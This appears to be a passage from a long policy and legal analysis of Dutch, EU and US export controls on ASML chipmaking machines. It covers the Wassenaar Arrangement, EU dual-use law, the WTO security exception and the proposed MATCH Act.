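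The EU used the same method in its 2026 update, which again included extra commitments by member states, according to The Brussels Times. This method replaced a consensus of 42 governments with one of 27. That removed Russia's veto but may have given each EU member a similar one, because the Commission's argument depends on all of them having accepted the commitments.

### Does the Arrangement stop a government from acting alone?

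A single member can block a Wassenaar listing, but this matters only to a government that wants the item on the common list. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands all restricted chipmaking tools without a Wassenaar decision. The Dutch government also moved faster on its own. It took less than six months to go from Schreinemacher's announcement to a licence requirement in force, about half the time the EU usually needs just to copy a change that Wassenaar members have already agreed.

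The consensus rule is a bigger obstacle to loosening controls than to tightening them. Wassenaar members could take EUV machines off their list only if the United States agreed. The Netherlands could not drop the licence requirement on its own either, because Annex I binds it. Since November 2025 the same has been true of ASML's most accurate immersion machines. The trade minister can still approve every sale of them but can no longer end the requirement with a Dutch order. The government can still end it for the NXT:1980i, which the EU left to the Dutch list that November.

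The second argument is that many countries incorporate the list into their laws. A decision in Vienna can put a tool under control in dozens of countries, including some outside the regime, which a Dutch list cannot do. In a statement to the countries in the Arms Trade Treaty, the Wassenaar Arrangement calls its lists "a global standard" and mentions regular talks with 45 partner countries.

The Wassenaar deadlock does less harm to controls on immersion lithography machines than to controls on etching and deposition tools, which more countries make. Dutch and Japanese controls are enough to cover every new immersion machine from an allied maker, so a wider listing would mainly catch used machines and parts that dealers sell from other countries.

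The third argument is that a country acting alone loses legitimacy and sales. A government that follows a Wassenaar decision can tell China that it is applying a standard agreed by 42 countries and not aimed at any one country. Without such a decision, it has to defend the controls as its own choice, as the Netherlands did when China condemned the 2024 extension of Dutch controls. The argument about sales is strongest for tools such as etching machines, which suppliers in other countries could provide instead.

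These drawbacks did not stop any of the three governments. Governments can also reduce them by acting in smaller groups, as EU members did in 2025. Holland High Tech says one aim of the Commission's move was to keep individual members from facing foreign pressure alone. An EU-wide rule gives China no single country to blame, although China could still punish the Netherlands if it believed the rule was a Dutch idea.

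### What EU law allows

The Arrangement itself puts no legal limit on stricter controls. EU law does, but it leaves more room than Dutch ministers suggest. Sjoerdsma has said that country neutrality follows from the Dual-Use Regulation, and that export control is different from an export ban. Yet governments have used Article 9 both to name countries and to impose bans:

- Germany requires a licence for some metal-coating equipment only if it is going to Iran.
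- Italy requires one for certain aircraft engines bound for Armenia, Iran, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan.
- Lithuania bans the road exports on its list outright.
- The Netherlands requires a licence to export any of 37 chemicals to Iraq, whoever the buyer is.

The Netherlands could therefore probably name China in its rules for the NXT:1980i if it gave convincing security reasons. A court might want stronger reasons than in these examples, because the examples mostly concern countries with a history of sanctions or weapons programmes, or possible trade routes to Russia. For machines in Annex I, the government could keep the common licence requirement and refuse more licences for exports to China. Its preference for country-neutral rules is mainly a policy choice, and a future minister could change it without waiting for the EU.

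Servicing is legally harder to restrict than exports. Article 9 covers only exports, and a repair by local staff may not involve one. Separate EU rules on technical assistance depend on how the customer will use the equipment, and mainly concern weapons of mass destruction and military use in countries under an arms embargo. The Dutch rules for items outside Annex I likewise ban help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them. Maintaining a scanner used to make phone processors does not fit any of these categories.

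A note in Annex I also says that once a government has authorised the export of a machine, the maker can supply, without another licence, the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain and repair it. A similar rule covers software. The Dutch national list uses the same notes, so if ASML sells an NXT:1980i to a Chinese fab under a Dutch licence, it can normally send the basic repair manual as well. The note does not exempt replacement parts, because they are goods.

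The rule is less clear for machines that ASML delivered before the Dutch requirement began. The note covers goods that are "not controlled or whose export has been authorised". An NXT:1980i that reached Shanghai in 2022 is now a controlled model, but the Dutch government never had to authorise its export. A lawyer could argue that the manual is exempt because the machine was uncontrolled when it left, or that the manual needs a licence because the model is controlled now. This matters for the MATCH Act because many of the machines it would cut off from servicing are already in China.

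The Dutch government would probably need a new legal basis for a general ban on servicing at advanced Chinese fabs. This gives some support to CSIS's view that matching American rules would take long legislative work. The Netherlands could restrict sales and spare parts much more easily.

### How fast the Netherlands could move

The administrative obstacles to controlling sales and parts are small. The ministry expected the 2024 order to produce 25 licence applications a year and cost companies no more than 29,000 euros annually. Officials need technical knowledge to describe the right machines, but the government already has most of the definitions they need.

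The Netherlands could probably also meet the MATCH Act's 150-day deadline if it wanted to. The first Dutch list took effect 177 days after it was announced, but that included nine weeks between publication and taking effect. The 2024 order took effect 51 days after the minister signed it, not counting the time officials spent preparing it.

An EU-wide control would be much harder to finish in time. In 2025, 176 days passed between the member states' declaration and the new Annex I, even though all 27 governments had already agreed. The two-month period for objections alone would take up about 40 per cent of the American deadline. In June 2026 the Commission began reviewing the Dual-Use Regulation, which could lead to closer coordination of national lists, but new legislation would take even longer.

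If Congress passes the bill, the Dutch government would probably have to decide whether to match American rules on sales before the EU could act with it. Other EU members could support the Dutch decision with their own control lists under Article 9, but most make no scanners, so they would be taking a political risk for the Netherlands while controlling few additional machines.

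## WTO law and the security exception

The World Trade Organization (WTO) requires its members to leave exports largely unrestricted and to treat one another equally. An export licence that officials can refuse probably breaks the first requirement, and a ban on sales to China alone would break both. Governments can defend such controls under an exception for essential security interests, but WTO panels have enforced limits on that exception since 2019. The exception probably covers the Dutch refusal to sell EUV machines to China, but it is less likely to cover a ban on immersion DUV machines for every Chinese factory. The Netherlands would have the most trouble defending a control that it adopted only because the United States had threatened it.

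### The rules an export licence can break

The main rules are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that now binds all WTO members. Three of its articles apply to a licence for a chipmaking machine.

| GATT article | What it requires | How a control on scanners could break it |
|---|---|---|
| XI:1 | No bans or restrictions on exports, except duties, taxes and other charges | ASML needs permission to export a scanner, and officials can refuse it |
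| I:1 | An advantage for goods going to one country must extend to like goods going to any member | Scanners for South Korea get licences more easily than scanners for China |
| XIII:1 | A restriction on exports to one member must apply in a similar way to all other countries | A ban covers China but not Taiwan |

Article XI:1 mentions export licences, but which ones it forbids is unsettled. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, sets out two readings. Article XI:1 may forbid only licences that share out a quota, such as permission to export part of a fixed yearly tonnage, or it may forbid any licence that a government is free to refuse.

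Two older rulings support the broader reading. In 1988 a panel found that Japan had broken the rule by taking up to three months to license semiconductor exports. In 1999 a panel on Indian import licences held that a discretionary licensing system is a restriction in itself, because officials can refuse some applications.

The evidence for the narrower reading is weak. When the United States, the EU and Japan challenged Chinese controls on rare earths, they used Article XI against the export quotas but not against the conditions that exporters had to meet, such as a minimum amount of capital. But the panel found that those conditions broke extra promises China had made when it joined the WTO, so the three complainants may have chosen the easier claim.

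No panel has applied Article XI to a licence imposed for security reasons, so Jaffe treats the point as open. A 2012 decision by WTO members requires governments to report all their export restrictions, including non-automatic licences, and to name the WTO provision that justifies each one. The security exception is among the provisions they can name, so security licences seem to breach Article XI and need the exception to justify them. WTO guidance applies the same approach to restrictions that come from other international agreements, so it would not be enough for the Netherlands to point out that EUV machines are on the Wassenaar list.

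### What country-neutral wording achieves

The Dutch rules name no country, but this does not help them comply with Article XI:1. A licence requirement for every destination restricts more trade than one for China alone. South Korea could also complain about the requirement, although it has little reason to while its companies get their machines.

Neutral wording is more useful against a claim of unequal treatment under Articles I and XIII, if officials also treat the applications equally. In 2000 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in a case about Canadian car imports that Article I covers discrimination in practice as well as in wording. China would not need to identify a particular sale the Dutch government had blocked. Jaffe explains that the GATT protects the conditions of competition, so a member can challenge a policy as such, possibly including an unwritten one that officials apply regularly.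 For EUV, Chinese lawyers could point to seven years without an approval.

Article I of the GATT applies to products, and a scanner bound for Shanghai is the same product as one bound for Taiwan. Dutch officials would answer that they refuse some applications because some buyers are more dangerous than others, but the government would probably have to defend that difference in treatment as a security measure rather than deny that it exists.

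Requiring different paperwork for different destinations can also breach Article I, which covers export formalities as well as outcomes. South Korea made this argument in 2019, when Japan tightened its controls on three products used in chipmaking. Exporters could no longer use one bulk licence for multiple shipments to South Korea, though they still could for other destinations. South Korea withdrew the complaint in March 2023, before a panel had ruled on it. Japan's bulk licences for chipmaking tools and the Dutch general licence for certain countries could face the same complaint today. Neutrally worded rules can still discriminate, although this is harder to prove.

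### Repairs and the services agreement

Spare parts are goods, so the GATT covers them. Repair work falls under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which mainly protects foreign companies that want to sell services in a member's market. The GATS has no general ban on restricting exports of services. China would therefore find it harder to challenge a Dutch ban on repairs in Shanghai than a Dutch ban on shipping spare parts there. EU law, by contrast, makes parts easier to control than repairs.

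China's GATS complaint against the United States is narrow. China alleges that Washington unfairly administers its rules on what Americans may do at Chinese fabs and gives affected companies no proper way to have decisions reviewed.

If China proved a breach, the respondent could turn to the security exception in GATS. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) prints it beside the GATT version. The GATS clause on military supplies covers only services that directly or indirectly provision a military establishment, and has no separate heading for trade in arms. To qualify for the exception, a ban on repairing scanners at a factory that makes chips for car brakes would therefore need either a link to the Chinese armed forces or an international emergency. Unlike the GATT clause, GATS also requires governments to keep the WTO's services council informed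 about security measures.

### The text of the exception and the US view

GATT Article XXI(b) lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also come under one of three headings:

- (i) it relates to nuclear materials
- (ii) it relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly serves to supply a military establishment
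- (iii) the government takes it in time of war or another emergency in international relations

The scope of the exception depends largely on how much of the clause the words "which it considers" govern. The United States argues that they govern all of it, including the three headings. On this view the exception is self-judging, meaning that a government decides for itself whether an emergency exists and what its security requires, and a panel can only note that the government has invoked the exception. US officials say the United States has held this position for more than 70 years, and that other members, including the EU and Canada, took the same position when their own security measures were challenged.

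The grammar allows the American reading. The objection to it is that the three headings would then not limit governments, since a government could declare any of them satisfied.

The negotiating history supports the United States less than it might expect. In July 1947 the Dutch delegate asked what "essential security interests" meant. The American delegate replied that a looser exception "would permit anything under the sun", and that the drafters had to stop countries from using security as cover for measures with a commercial purpose.

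Two years later, GATT members took a more generous approach when Czechoslovakia complained that the United States licensed exports to some countries but not to others. Czechoslovakia warned that practically anything could count as part of a country's potential for war. The members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 and did not examine whether the licences broke Article I. The vote shows that governments were once reluctant to question each other's security claims, but it is weak evidence of what the text means, because the members were voting on a Cold War dispute and gave hardly any legal reasoning.

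### How panels have read it

No panel interpreted the exception until 2019. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and it argued that the panel had no power to review this. The panel disagreed. Its approach, which a second panel set out more formally a year later, has four steps:

1. Was there a war or another emergency in international relations? The panel decides this on the facts.
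2. Did the government act while the emergency lasted? The panel decides this too.
3. Has the government explained which essential security interests are at stake? It may choose them, but it must do so in good faith.
4. Is it plausible that the measure protects those interests? The panel intervenes only if the link is implausible.

After that, the government alone judges whether the measure is necessary.

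The panel described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. An ordinary political or economic dispute is not enough. Essential security interests are those connected with a state's basic functions of protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. The further the situation is from war, the more precisely a government has to explain its interests. The panel's example of obvious abuse was a government relabeling its trade interests as security interests. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had involved armed conflict and the restrictions were plausibly connected to it.

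The 2020 case arose after Saudi Arabia cut all ties with Qatar. The panel accepted that this was an emergency even though there was no fighting. It excused measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, since Saudi Arabia was trying to end all contact between the two populations. But it did not excuse the Saudi refusal to prosecute a pirate channel that copied the broadcaster's programmes. The panel saw no plausible way that tolerating piracy protected Saudis from terrorism, and the piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries.

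WTO panels ruled against two sets of US measures in December 2022. The United States had defended its steel and aluminium tariffs partly by citing the need to supply its military, and had defended its rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China" by citing Chinese repression there. The panels found no emergency in international relations in either case. The labelling panel said that an emergency must be of "the utmost gravity", with relations between countries at or near breaking point, which is a stricter test than the "heightened tension" of 2019.

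| Dispute | Measure | Was there an emergency? | Did the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2019 | Restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Obstacles to hiring Saudi lawyers | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | No prosecution of a pirate broadcaster | Yes | No, because the link was implausible |
| United States, 2022 | Tariffs on steel and aluminium | No | No |
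| United States, 2022 | "China" labels on goods from Hong Kong | No | No |

The United States appealed the 2022 reports. The Appellate Body no longer has any members to hear appeals, so the reports have not become binding, although a later panel could still adopt their reasoning.

These rulings make the emergency heading a poor defence for the Netherlands. Dutch and Chinese ministers were still agreeing to more talks in late November 2026, so relations are far from breaking down. The Dutch government might instead rely on Russia's war in Ukraine, because the clause does not explicitly require the emergency to involve the country whose trade is restricted. It would then have to explain how scanners in Chinese fabs threaten the Netherlands through that war, an argument it did not make in its 2023 order on chipmaking tools.

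The heading on military supplies fits chipmaking tools better, but no panel has ruled on how it applies. The panel on Hong Kong labels suggested that this heading does not require a grave crisis. The 2019 panel noted that the words "relating to" in another GATT exception require a close and genuine relationship between a measure and its aim. According to Jaffe, the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda has proposed that panels consider how likely the item is to reach a military establishment, how sensitive and widely used it is, and whether the country imposing the control faces military tension. The last factor would help the United States and Japan more than the Netherlands.

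### Refusing EUV machines to China

If China challenged the Dutch government's refusal to let ASML sell EUV machines to Chinese fabs, it would probably establish a breach. Officials can refuse the export licence, which violates Article XI:1 if the article is read broadly, and customers in Taiwan and South Korea receive machines that Chinese customers do not.

The Netherlands would then have to connect the refusal to military supplies. A scanner is two steps from a weapon, because a fab has to make chips with it and someone has to build those chips into military equipment. But the heading covers indirect supply, and the 2023 order, whose list covered EUV as well as immersion machines, already linked the chips to advanced weapons. Jaffe cites a 2024 Reuters report that the Chinese military had acquired Nvidia processors despite US controls, and thinks this helps bring even ordinary commercial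 chips under the heading.

China's best reply would be that most chips made with EUV go into phones and data centres. If the exception covers only trade whose purpose is military supply, an occasional military customer may not be enough. But a panel that required proof of that purpose for each machine would leave governments almost unable to control dual-use goods, and few members would want that.

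The remaining steps are easier. Keeping advanced chips out of weapons that could threaten the Netherlands or its allies is a recognisable security interest, and withholding the machines that make the chips is a plausible way to protect it. China also weakened its own position in its complaint against the United States. There it contrasted the 2,800 items on the American control list with about 1,800 under international agreements, which implies that internationally agreed controls, such as the one on EUV machines, are acceptable. The Netherlands would therefore have a good chance of winning.

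### Denying immersion machines to every Chinese factory

A countrywide ban on immersion DUV machines, as the MATCH Act would require, would be easier for China to challenge. The rule would name China, so China would not have to prove discrimination from patterns in licensing decisions. The ban would also affect factories that make older chips for cars and household appliances.

The link to military supply is much weaker for these factories. Suppose Chinese companies order 70 immersion machines in a year, and Dutch officials have evidence that 10 would go to fabs with military customers. Refusing those 10 clearly relates to military supply. To justify refusing the other 60, the government would have to argue that a fab could switch to military chips after delivery, or that new machines for simple chips would free better ones for advanced work.

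A scanner can free resources that an army could use, but so can a new generator or a truck, so this reasoning would cover almost any useful machine. Czechoslovakia raised this objection in 1949, and a panel today would probably look for some limit. The Dutch government could suggest one by showing that scanners are unusually flexible, last for decades and are very hard to monitor after delivery. It would need evidence of Chinese fabs that had changed what they make.

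A licensing system that examines each buyer is easier to defend than a ban. The 2023 order says that officials need to check the end user and end use in advance, which helps separate military supply from the rest of the trade in a way that a ban does not. In 2012 a panel on Chinese raw materials held that a licence may enforce a restriction justified by another WTO provision but may not add a further one. It found that giving officials "unfettered or undefined discretion" went too far. A Dutch licence that followed published security criteria would therefore be safer than one that the minister could refuse for any reason.

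The plausibility test is easier to meet. The United Arab Emirates called it "a very low bar" in the Saudi case, and a government that feared military use of Chinese chips could probably meet it even with a broad ban. Continued sales of other sensitive goods would not necessarily defeat the argument. According to Ma, trade minister Sjoerdsma complained in November that Washington allows sales of some advanced AI chips to China while asking its allies for tighter controls, and said "That doesn't add up". China could make the same point to a panel, but the 2019 panel accepted Russia's restrictions even though some trade across the Ukrainian border had continued.

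The motive for a broad ban could cause more trouble. China already accuses the United States of using export controls to protect a commercial lead, and it cites a US law that mentions American leadership in science and technology. It could also quote Schreinemacher's 2023 letter against the Netherlands, because the letter gave technological leadership as a reason, though ministers no longer do. The accusation becomes more credible as a ban covers more civilian factories.

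### A control adopted because an ally threatened sanctions

If the Netherlands adopted the same ban because the United States would otherwise apply its own rules to ASML, the Dutch government would have to say what its own security interest was, because Article XXI(b) allows a member to protect "its" essential security interests. It could give at least three answers.

The Netherlands could not justify its export ban solely on the ground that it protects American security, because the WTO security exception does not mention the security of other countries.

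The Dutch government could argue that its own security depends on American security. The United States helps to defend the Netherlands, so a Chinese military advantage over American forces could leave the Netherlands less safe. The 2023 order already refers to the long-term security interests of the Netherlands and its allies. If Washington had threatened to withhold weapons or intelligence, the Dutch security interest would be even easier to explain. WTO panels let each government define its security interests in good faith, so this argument could succeed if the government supported it with a real assessment.

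The Netherlands could instead admit that it wanted to protect ASML from American sanctions. A panel would almost certainly reject this as a trade interest. ASML matters a great deal to the Dutch economy, but losing sales is not a threat to the country's territory or people of the kind the 2019 panel described.

The second answer conflicts with what Dutch ministers have been saying for months. On 25 November, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The next day, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the government opposed measures that could undermine Dutch sovereignty, particularly on national security, as Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) reported. Ten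 Dutch MPs then proposed a motion saying that the bill could harm the national security interests of the Netherlands and Europe. Alongside Prime Minister Jetten in Paris, President Emmanuel Macron of France called for solidarity with any EU country "subjected to economic pressure", according to Chen (2026), in *US bid to extend China tech curbs*.

All three reports come from Chinese state media, so China has evidently noticed these statements. The exception requires that a government itself consider its measure necessary. If the Netherlands adopted the ban a few months later, Chinese lawyers could argue that the Dutch government did not consider it necessary. Jetten has said that existing rules make the bill unnecessary, which is almost exactly what China would need to prove.

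Foreign pressure would not automatically defeat the Dutch defence. Panels have asked whether the stated security interest is genuine and whether the measure is plausibly linked to it, not whether security was the only motive. The heading on military supplies doesn't depend on motive in the same way. It refers to "a military establishment", which can be China's. The Dutch defence would be stronger if the Netherlands published new evidence about military use of immersion machines and designed the control to fit that evidence, even if the American deadline had prompted the work. The defence would look much weaker if the control copied the American text and arrived just before the deadline.

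The Netherlands could avoid the problem by refusing to adopt the ban. If the United States then restricted Dutch machines under its own law, it would have to defend the restriction at the WTO. The outcome of such a case is uncertain, since Jaffe lists controls that reach beyond a country's borders among the questions that still need study. Trade law therefore gives the Netherlands some reason to leave an unwanted control to the United States, but its wish to keep licensing decisions at home is a reason to adopt its own.

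### China's case against the United States

The United States is the only country against which China has brought a WTO case over chip export controls. China requested consultations on 12 December 2022 about the controls the US had introduced that October (dispute DS615).

China's complaint cites the GATT rules on equal treatment, export restrictions, and the prompt publication and fair application of trade rules. It also cites the WTO agreements on services, investment measures and intellectual property. China says that traders may have to go through as many as 29 steps to work out and meet their obligations under the US system, and that US rules on foreign-made goods compel other WTO members to follow US policy. If that last allegation were proved, it could be harder for the Netherlands to defend a control of its own.

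The United States agreed to consultations but said that national security was a political matter that the WTO could not review or resolve. It let Taiwan join them but refused Russia. China expanded its complaint twice in 2023 and again in January 2025, after Washington's controls of December 2024. In spring 2023 it also criticised the American controls in the WTO's goods council, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Criticizes US Semiconductor Law as "Supply Chain Disruption"*.

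China has not taken the dispute to a panel, so neither side has had to prove its case. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* still lists the dispute as pending, and the latest documents there date from February 2023.

China may have good reasons to wait before seeking a ruling. If it won, the United States could appeal and prevent the ruling from taking effect, and if it lost, every government with chip controls could cite the result. China also has its own export controls, such as licences for gallium and germanium. A ruling that discretionary licences break Article XI, or that the exception for military supplies is narrow, would make those controls harder to defend. Even without a ruling, the complaint is useful to China because it puts the accusation on record with little effort.

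### Why the rules may weigh more on allies

The same WTO rules apply to the United States and its allies, but Washington has more ways to avoid their effects. It denies that panels can review security measures, and it has made the appeal system unworkable by blocking appointments to the Appellate Body. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* lists the American objections to the body, which include missed deadlines, advisory opinions and treating earlier decisions as binding. Other members have tried to resolve the dispute through negotiation. *The conundrum of the essential security exception*, by the US law firm Akin Gump, explains that Washington made the reviewability of Article XXI(b) a major obstacle in those talks.

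The EU cannot easily copy the American defence, because it has argued the opposite. WTO's *Russia* (2019), the panel report on the transit dispute, lists the EU, Japan, China and the United States among the third parties. The EU told the panel that it could review whether an emergency existed, whether the security interests were plausible and whether the measure could protect them. It added that panels should check whether a government had properly considered the interests of other affected countries. Japan accepted in the Saudi case that panels decide for themselves whether there is an emergency.

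If China challenged the Dutch controls, the European Commission would normally handle the case, and China could use the EU's own arguments against it. The EU published them in a submission on its website. Russia complained that this broke the confidentiality rules, but the panel found no breach.

The EU's position leaves governments considerable freedom, since it accepts that each member can choose its own level of protection and that panels should show deference. A carefully explained control on EUV machines would probably meet the EU's proposed standard. A ban on immersion machines for every civilian factory would be less likely to meet it, especially if foreign-owned factories in third countries' supply chains lost access to Chinese chips and the government had never considered the effect on them.

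If China won a WTO case against the Netherlands, the usual remedy would let it suspend some of its trade obligations towards the Netherlands until the Dutch rule changed. The WTO could not cancel a Dutch licence decision itself. China has already restricted trade without waiting for permission, so a ruling would mainly let it present such restrictions as lawful. That matters more to governments that defend their policies by appealing to international rules, as the Dutch government does.

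### Where WTO law is binding and where it is only an argument

Under international law, the GATT binds both the EU and the Netherlands, and any WTO member can bring a complaint against them. Its effect inside the EU is much weaker because EU courts do not normally let companies challenge a measure for breaking WTO law. A Chinese fab that failed to get a scanner would have to rely mainly on other arguments.

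The 2023 Dutch order rests on the public security ground in Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which is the legal test that matters in practice. The explanatory note in the Staatscourant calls the licence requirement proportionate but does not mention the WTO or the GATT. The order also does not require officials to check whether refusing a particular licence would be consistent with trade law.

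The two tests overlap, however, because evidence that a machine could help to make weapons supports both the public security ground in EU law and the military supply heading in the GATT. Other parts of the note would be less helpful to a WTO panel. It warns of "other, significant" long-term implications for the security of the Netherlands and its allies but does not say what they are. A Dutch court might accept that as background to a licence requirement, but a panel would probably ask for more detail because the control is so far removed from armed conflict.

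## US rules that reach foreign-made machines, and the MATCH Act

The United States claims authority over some foreign-made machines, even when one foreign company sells them to another, because they contain American parts or depend on American technology. It has so far made limited use of this authority against Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. The MATCH Act would require American officials to use it against any ally that failed to match US controls in time. A similar American order caused a confrontation with Europe in 1982, when a court in The Hague told a Dutch company to deliver its goods anyway. President Ronald Reagan ended that dispute by withdrawing the order, but a president could not so easily undo an act of Congress.

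### Two ways to claim authority over a Dutch machine

The de minimis rule counts American content. Suppose ASML builds an NXT:1980i in the Netherlands and sells it to a Chinese fab for 60 million dollars. With made-up figures for the parts, the calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the American parts, including the laser from Cymer: 12 million dollars.
2. Keep only the parts that would need a US licence if someone shipped them to China on their own: 9 million dollars.
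3. Divide by the price of the machine: 9 / 60 = 15 per cent.
4. Compare the result with the threshold, which for China is normally 25 per cent.

The machine is below the threshold, so this rule gives the United States no authority over the sale. If the threshold were zero, a single controlled part worth 6,000 dollars, or 0.01 per cent of the price, would give it that authority.

The foreign direct product rule depends on how a company made the machine, not on its share of American content. The rule has several versions, each with two tests. The maker must have used certain American software or technology, or a factory whose essential equipment came from such technology, and the machine must be going to a country, buyer or use listed in the rule. If the NXT:1980i meets both tests, US rules apply even if ASML has replaced every American part in it. The rule dates from 1959, but Washington began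 using it on a large scale only in 2020, against chips that foreign fabs made for Huawei.

Authority over a machine lets the Commerce Department require a licence to sell it, but does not itself ban the sale. The department can then exempt certain countries, approve the sale or refuse it. According to ChinaTalk, if a foreign company ignores a refusal, the United States can fine it, seize its American assets or cut it off from American technology. ASML would fear losing access to American technology most.

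### How earlier rules treated Dutch and Japanese exports

The October 2023 rule on the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i in effect set a zero threshold for US content in machines meant for advanced chip production. The Netherlands later introduced its own licence requirement, which was enough to return the applications to The Hague, even though Dutch officials could still approve sales. Under the MATCH Act, Washington would also judge their licensing decisions.

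The United States claimed authority over more foreign-made tools in December 2024, but allied companies still had exemptions in 2026. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), an April version of the MATCH Act, lists "removing existing license exemptions" for allied supplier countries as one way to extend American controls. It defines allied supplier countries as those that make the most important tools, which would include the Netherlands and Japan.

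### The timetable in the original bill

Michael Baumgartner introduced the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April 2026, with five Republicans and five Democrats as co-sponsors. The bill sets a time limit that runs from the day it becomes law.

| Time after the bill becomes law | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediately | US officials start asking allies to match American controls |
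| 60 days | Officials give Congress a list of the equipment and factories the law covers |
| 90 days | They brief Congress on which allies have not complied and what incentives might persuade them |
| 150 days | They certify that every ally has complied, or extend US controls to those that have not |
| Up to 240 days | The latest deadline if officials use their one waiver, of up to 90 days |
| 5 years | The law expires |

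If the president signed such a law on 20 December 2026, the deadline would be 19 May 2027, or 17 August with the full waiver. To use the waiver, officials would have to certify that at least one allied government was taking concrete steps towards compliance. Chinese fabs could use the delay to stockpile machines.

### The machines and factories it covers

The original bill covers equipment that no "country of concern" makes in high volume with capabilities comparable to those of the market leader's product. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and any others that the secretary of state adds from a list of arms-embargoed countries. Whatever officials conclude about Chinese competition, the law would cover at least:

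- all equipment, materials and software for chipmaking that already need a US licence for any destination in a country of concern
- all immersion DUV machines
- tools for making vertical connections through silicon, which manufacturers use to stack memory chips
- etching tools that work at very low temperatures, which help to make deep, narrow holes in NAND memory
- tools for depositing cobalt, a metal used in fine wiring

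The bill covers immersion machines "regardless of overlay", so it would remove the distinction the Dutch list depends on. ASML could not sell the NXT:1965i to a Chinese-owned fab, even though the machine is too inaccurate to need a Dutch licence.

Deciding whether a Chinese tool is comparable could be difficult. The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced on 13 April, proposes a test. A Chinese tool counts as comparable if advanced chipmakers outside the countries of concern would be equally willing to use it, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision. This standard is demanding because a Chinese etching tool might be good enough for SMIC but still less attractive to TSMC than one from Tokyo Electron. Allies would then have to withhold their tool even though Chinese fabs could buy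 a substitute at home.

The bill sets two kinds of restriction. A countrywide control would apply to the equipment above at any factory in a country of concern. A broader ban would stop companies supplying almost anything subject to US rules to certain "covered facilities". These include fabs that make advanced chips, any facility that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker owns or has ever owned, and the facilities of those companies' partners in joint ventures or research agreements. The bill does not say that the partners' facilities must be in China, so read literally, it could cover a European laboratory that does joint research with a Chinese toolmaker.

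The Chinese-owned factory in the earlier example, which makes chips for car brakes, isn't a covered facility if it has no links to the named companies. The countrywide control would still stop it from buying an immersion scanner. It would also lose support for the scanners it has, because the bill's countrywide control includes servicing. This includes calibration, repair, software updates, training and maintenance advice, whether provided in person or remotely, so an ASML engineer in the Netherlands could not talk the factory's staff through a repair.

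The exemption for foreign-owned factories in China covers only those that exist when the bill becomes law. If Samsung built a new fab next to its existing one in Xi'an, the new one would not qualify. The existing fab would lose its exemption if Samsung sold it to a Chinese company, so Samsung would probably get a lower price for it.

### What an ally would have to do

An allied government would have to refuse licences for the listed equipment throughout China, and for a wider range of goods and servicing at the covered facilities. Other policies would also qualify under the bill if they had "the same practical effect". The Netherlands could keep a rule that names no country if its officials refused licences for every Chinese-owned buyer. That might spare the government some legislation, but case-by-case review would become a formality.

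If an ally didn't comply, the United States could extend its rules in two ways. It could claim jurisdiction over the finished machine, or it could restrict what foreign companies do with American components. Under the second method, Cymer might need a promise from ASML that no scanner containing Cymer's lasers would go to a Chinese-owned fab. This method is easier to defend as a rule about American exports because it starts from an American product, but both methods would keep the scanner from the Chinese fab.

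The direct method would cover foreign-made goods with any controlled American content, and goods containing chips presumed to be made with American technology, software or equipment. A scanner contains many chips, and nearly all fabs use some American tools. ASML could replace every American part and still fall under the rule because a Taiwanese fab had used an Applied Materials machine to make a control chip.

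Once an ally complied, the United States could withdraw the controls it had extended to that country's exports. If American officials later decided that the ally had weakened its policy, they would have to restore the controls within 60 days. To make that judgment about the Netherlands, they would need some way to check confidential Dutch licensing decisions.

The House and Senate bills differ when only some allies comply, although ChinaTalk considers them identical in substance. The House bill requires one certificate for all allies. Germany might count as one of them, since the definition of equipment includes components and Zeiss makes the optics. If any of these countries missed the deadline, the new US rule on servicing would apply to every company's tools at covered facilities. Tokyo Electron could then need US permission to repair its machines there because the Netherlands had refused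 to comply, even if Japan had complied. The Senate bill treats each country separately and applies the servicing rule only to tools from a country that has not complied.

The Senate text also describes an agreement with "positive incentives" as the best route to alignment. Before extending controls to an ally, officials would have to certify that diplomacy had failed and that more delay would materially harm US national security. A president who wanted to avoid a dispute with the Dutch could decline to make that finding.

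### From the April bills to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The text the committee worked from gave allies more time.

| | House bill as introduced | Committee text |
|---|---|---|
| List of equipment and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Briefing or report on allies | 90 days | 120 days |
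| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest waiver | 90 days | 60 days |
| Treatment of licence applications | Refuse | Refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve |
| Expiry | 5 years | 5 years |

The committee text was tougher in other respects. The Commerce Department would have to write to the heads of foreign toolmakers to explain the new rules and the penalties for breaking them, which can include up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. The text also made explicit that an ally could lose its exemption because of its licensing "policies or practices", even if its written rules had not changed.

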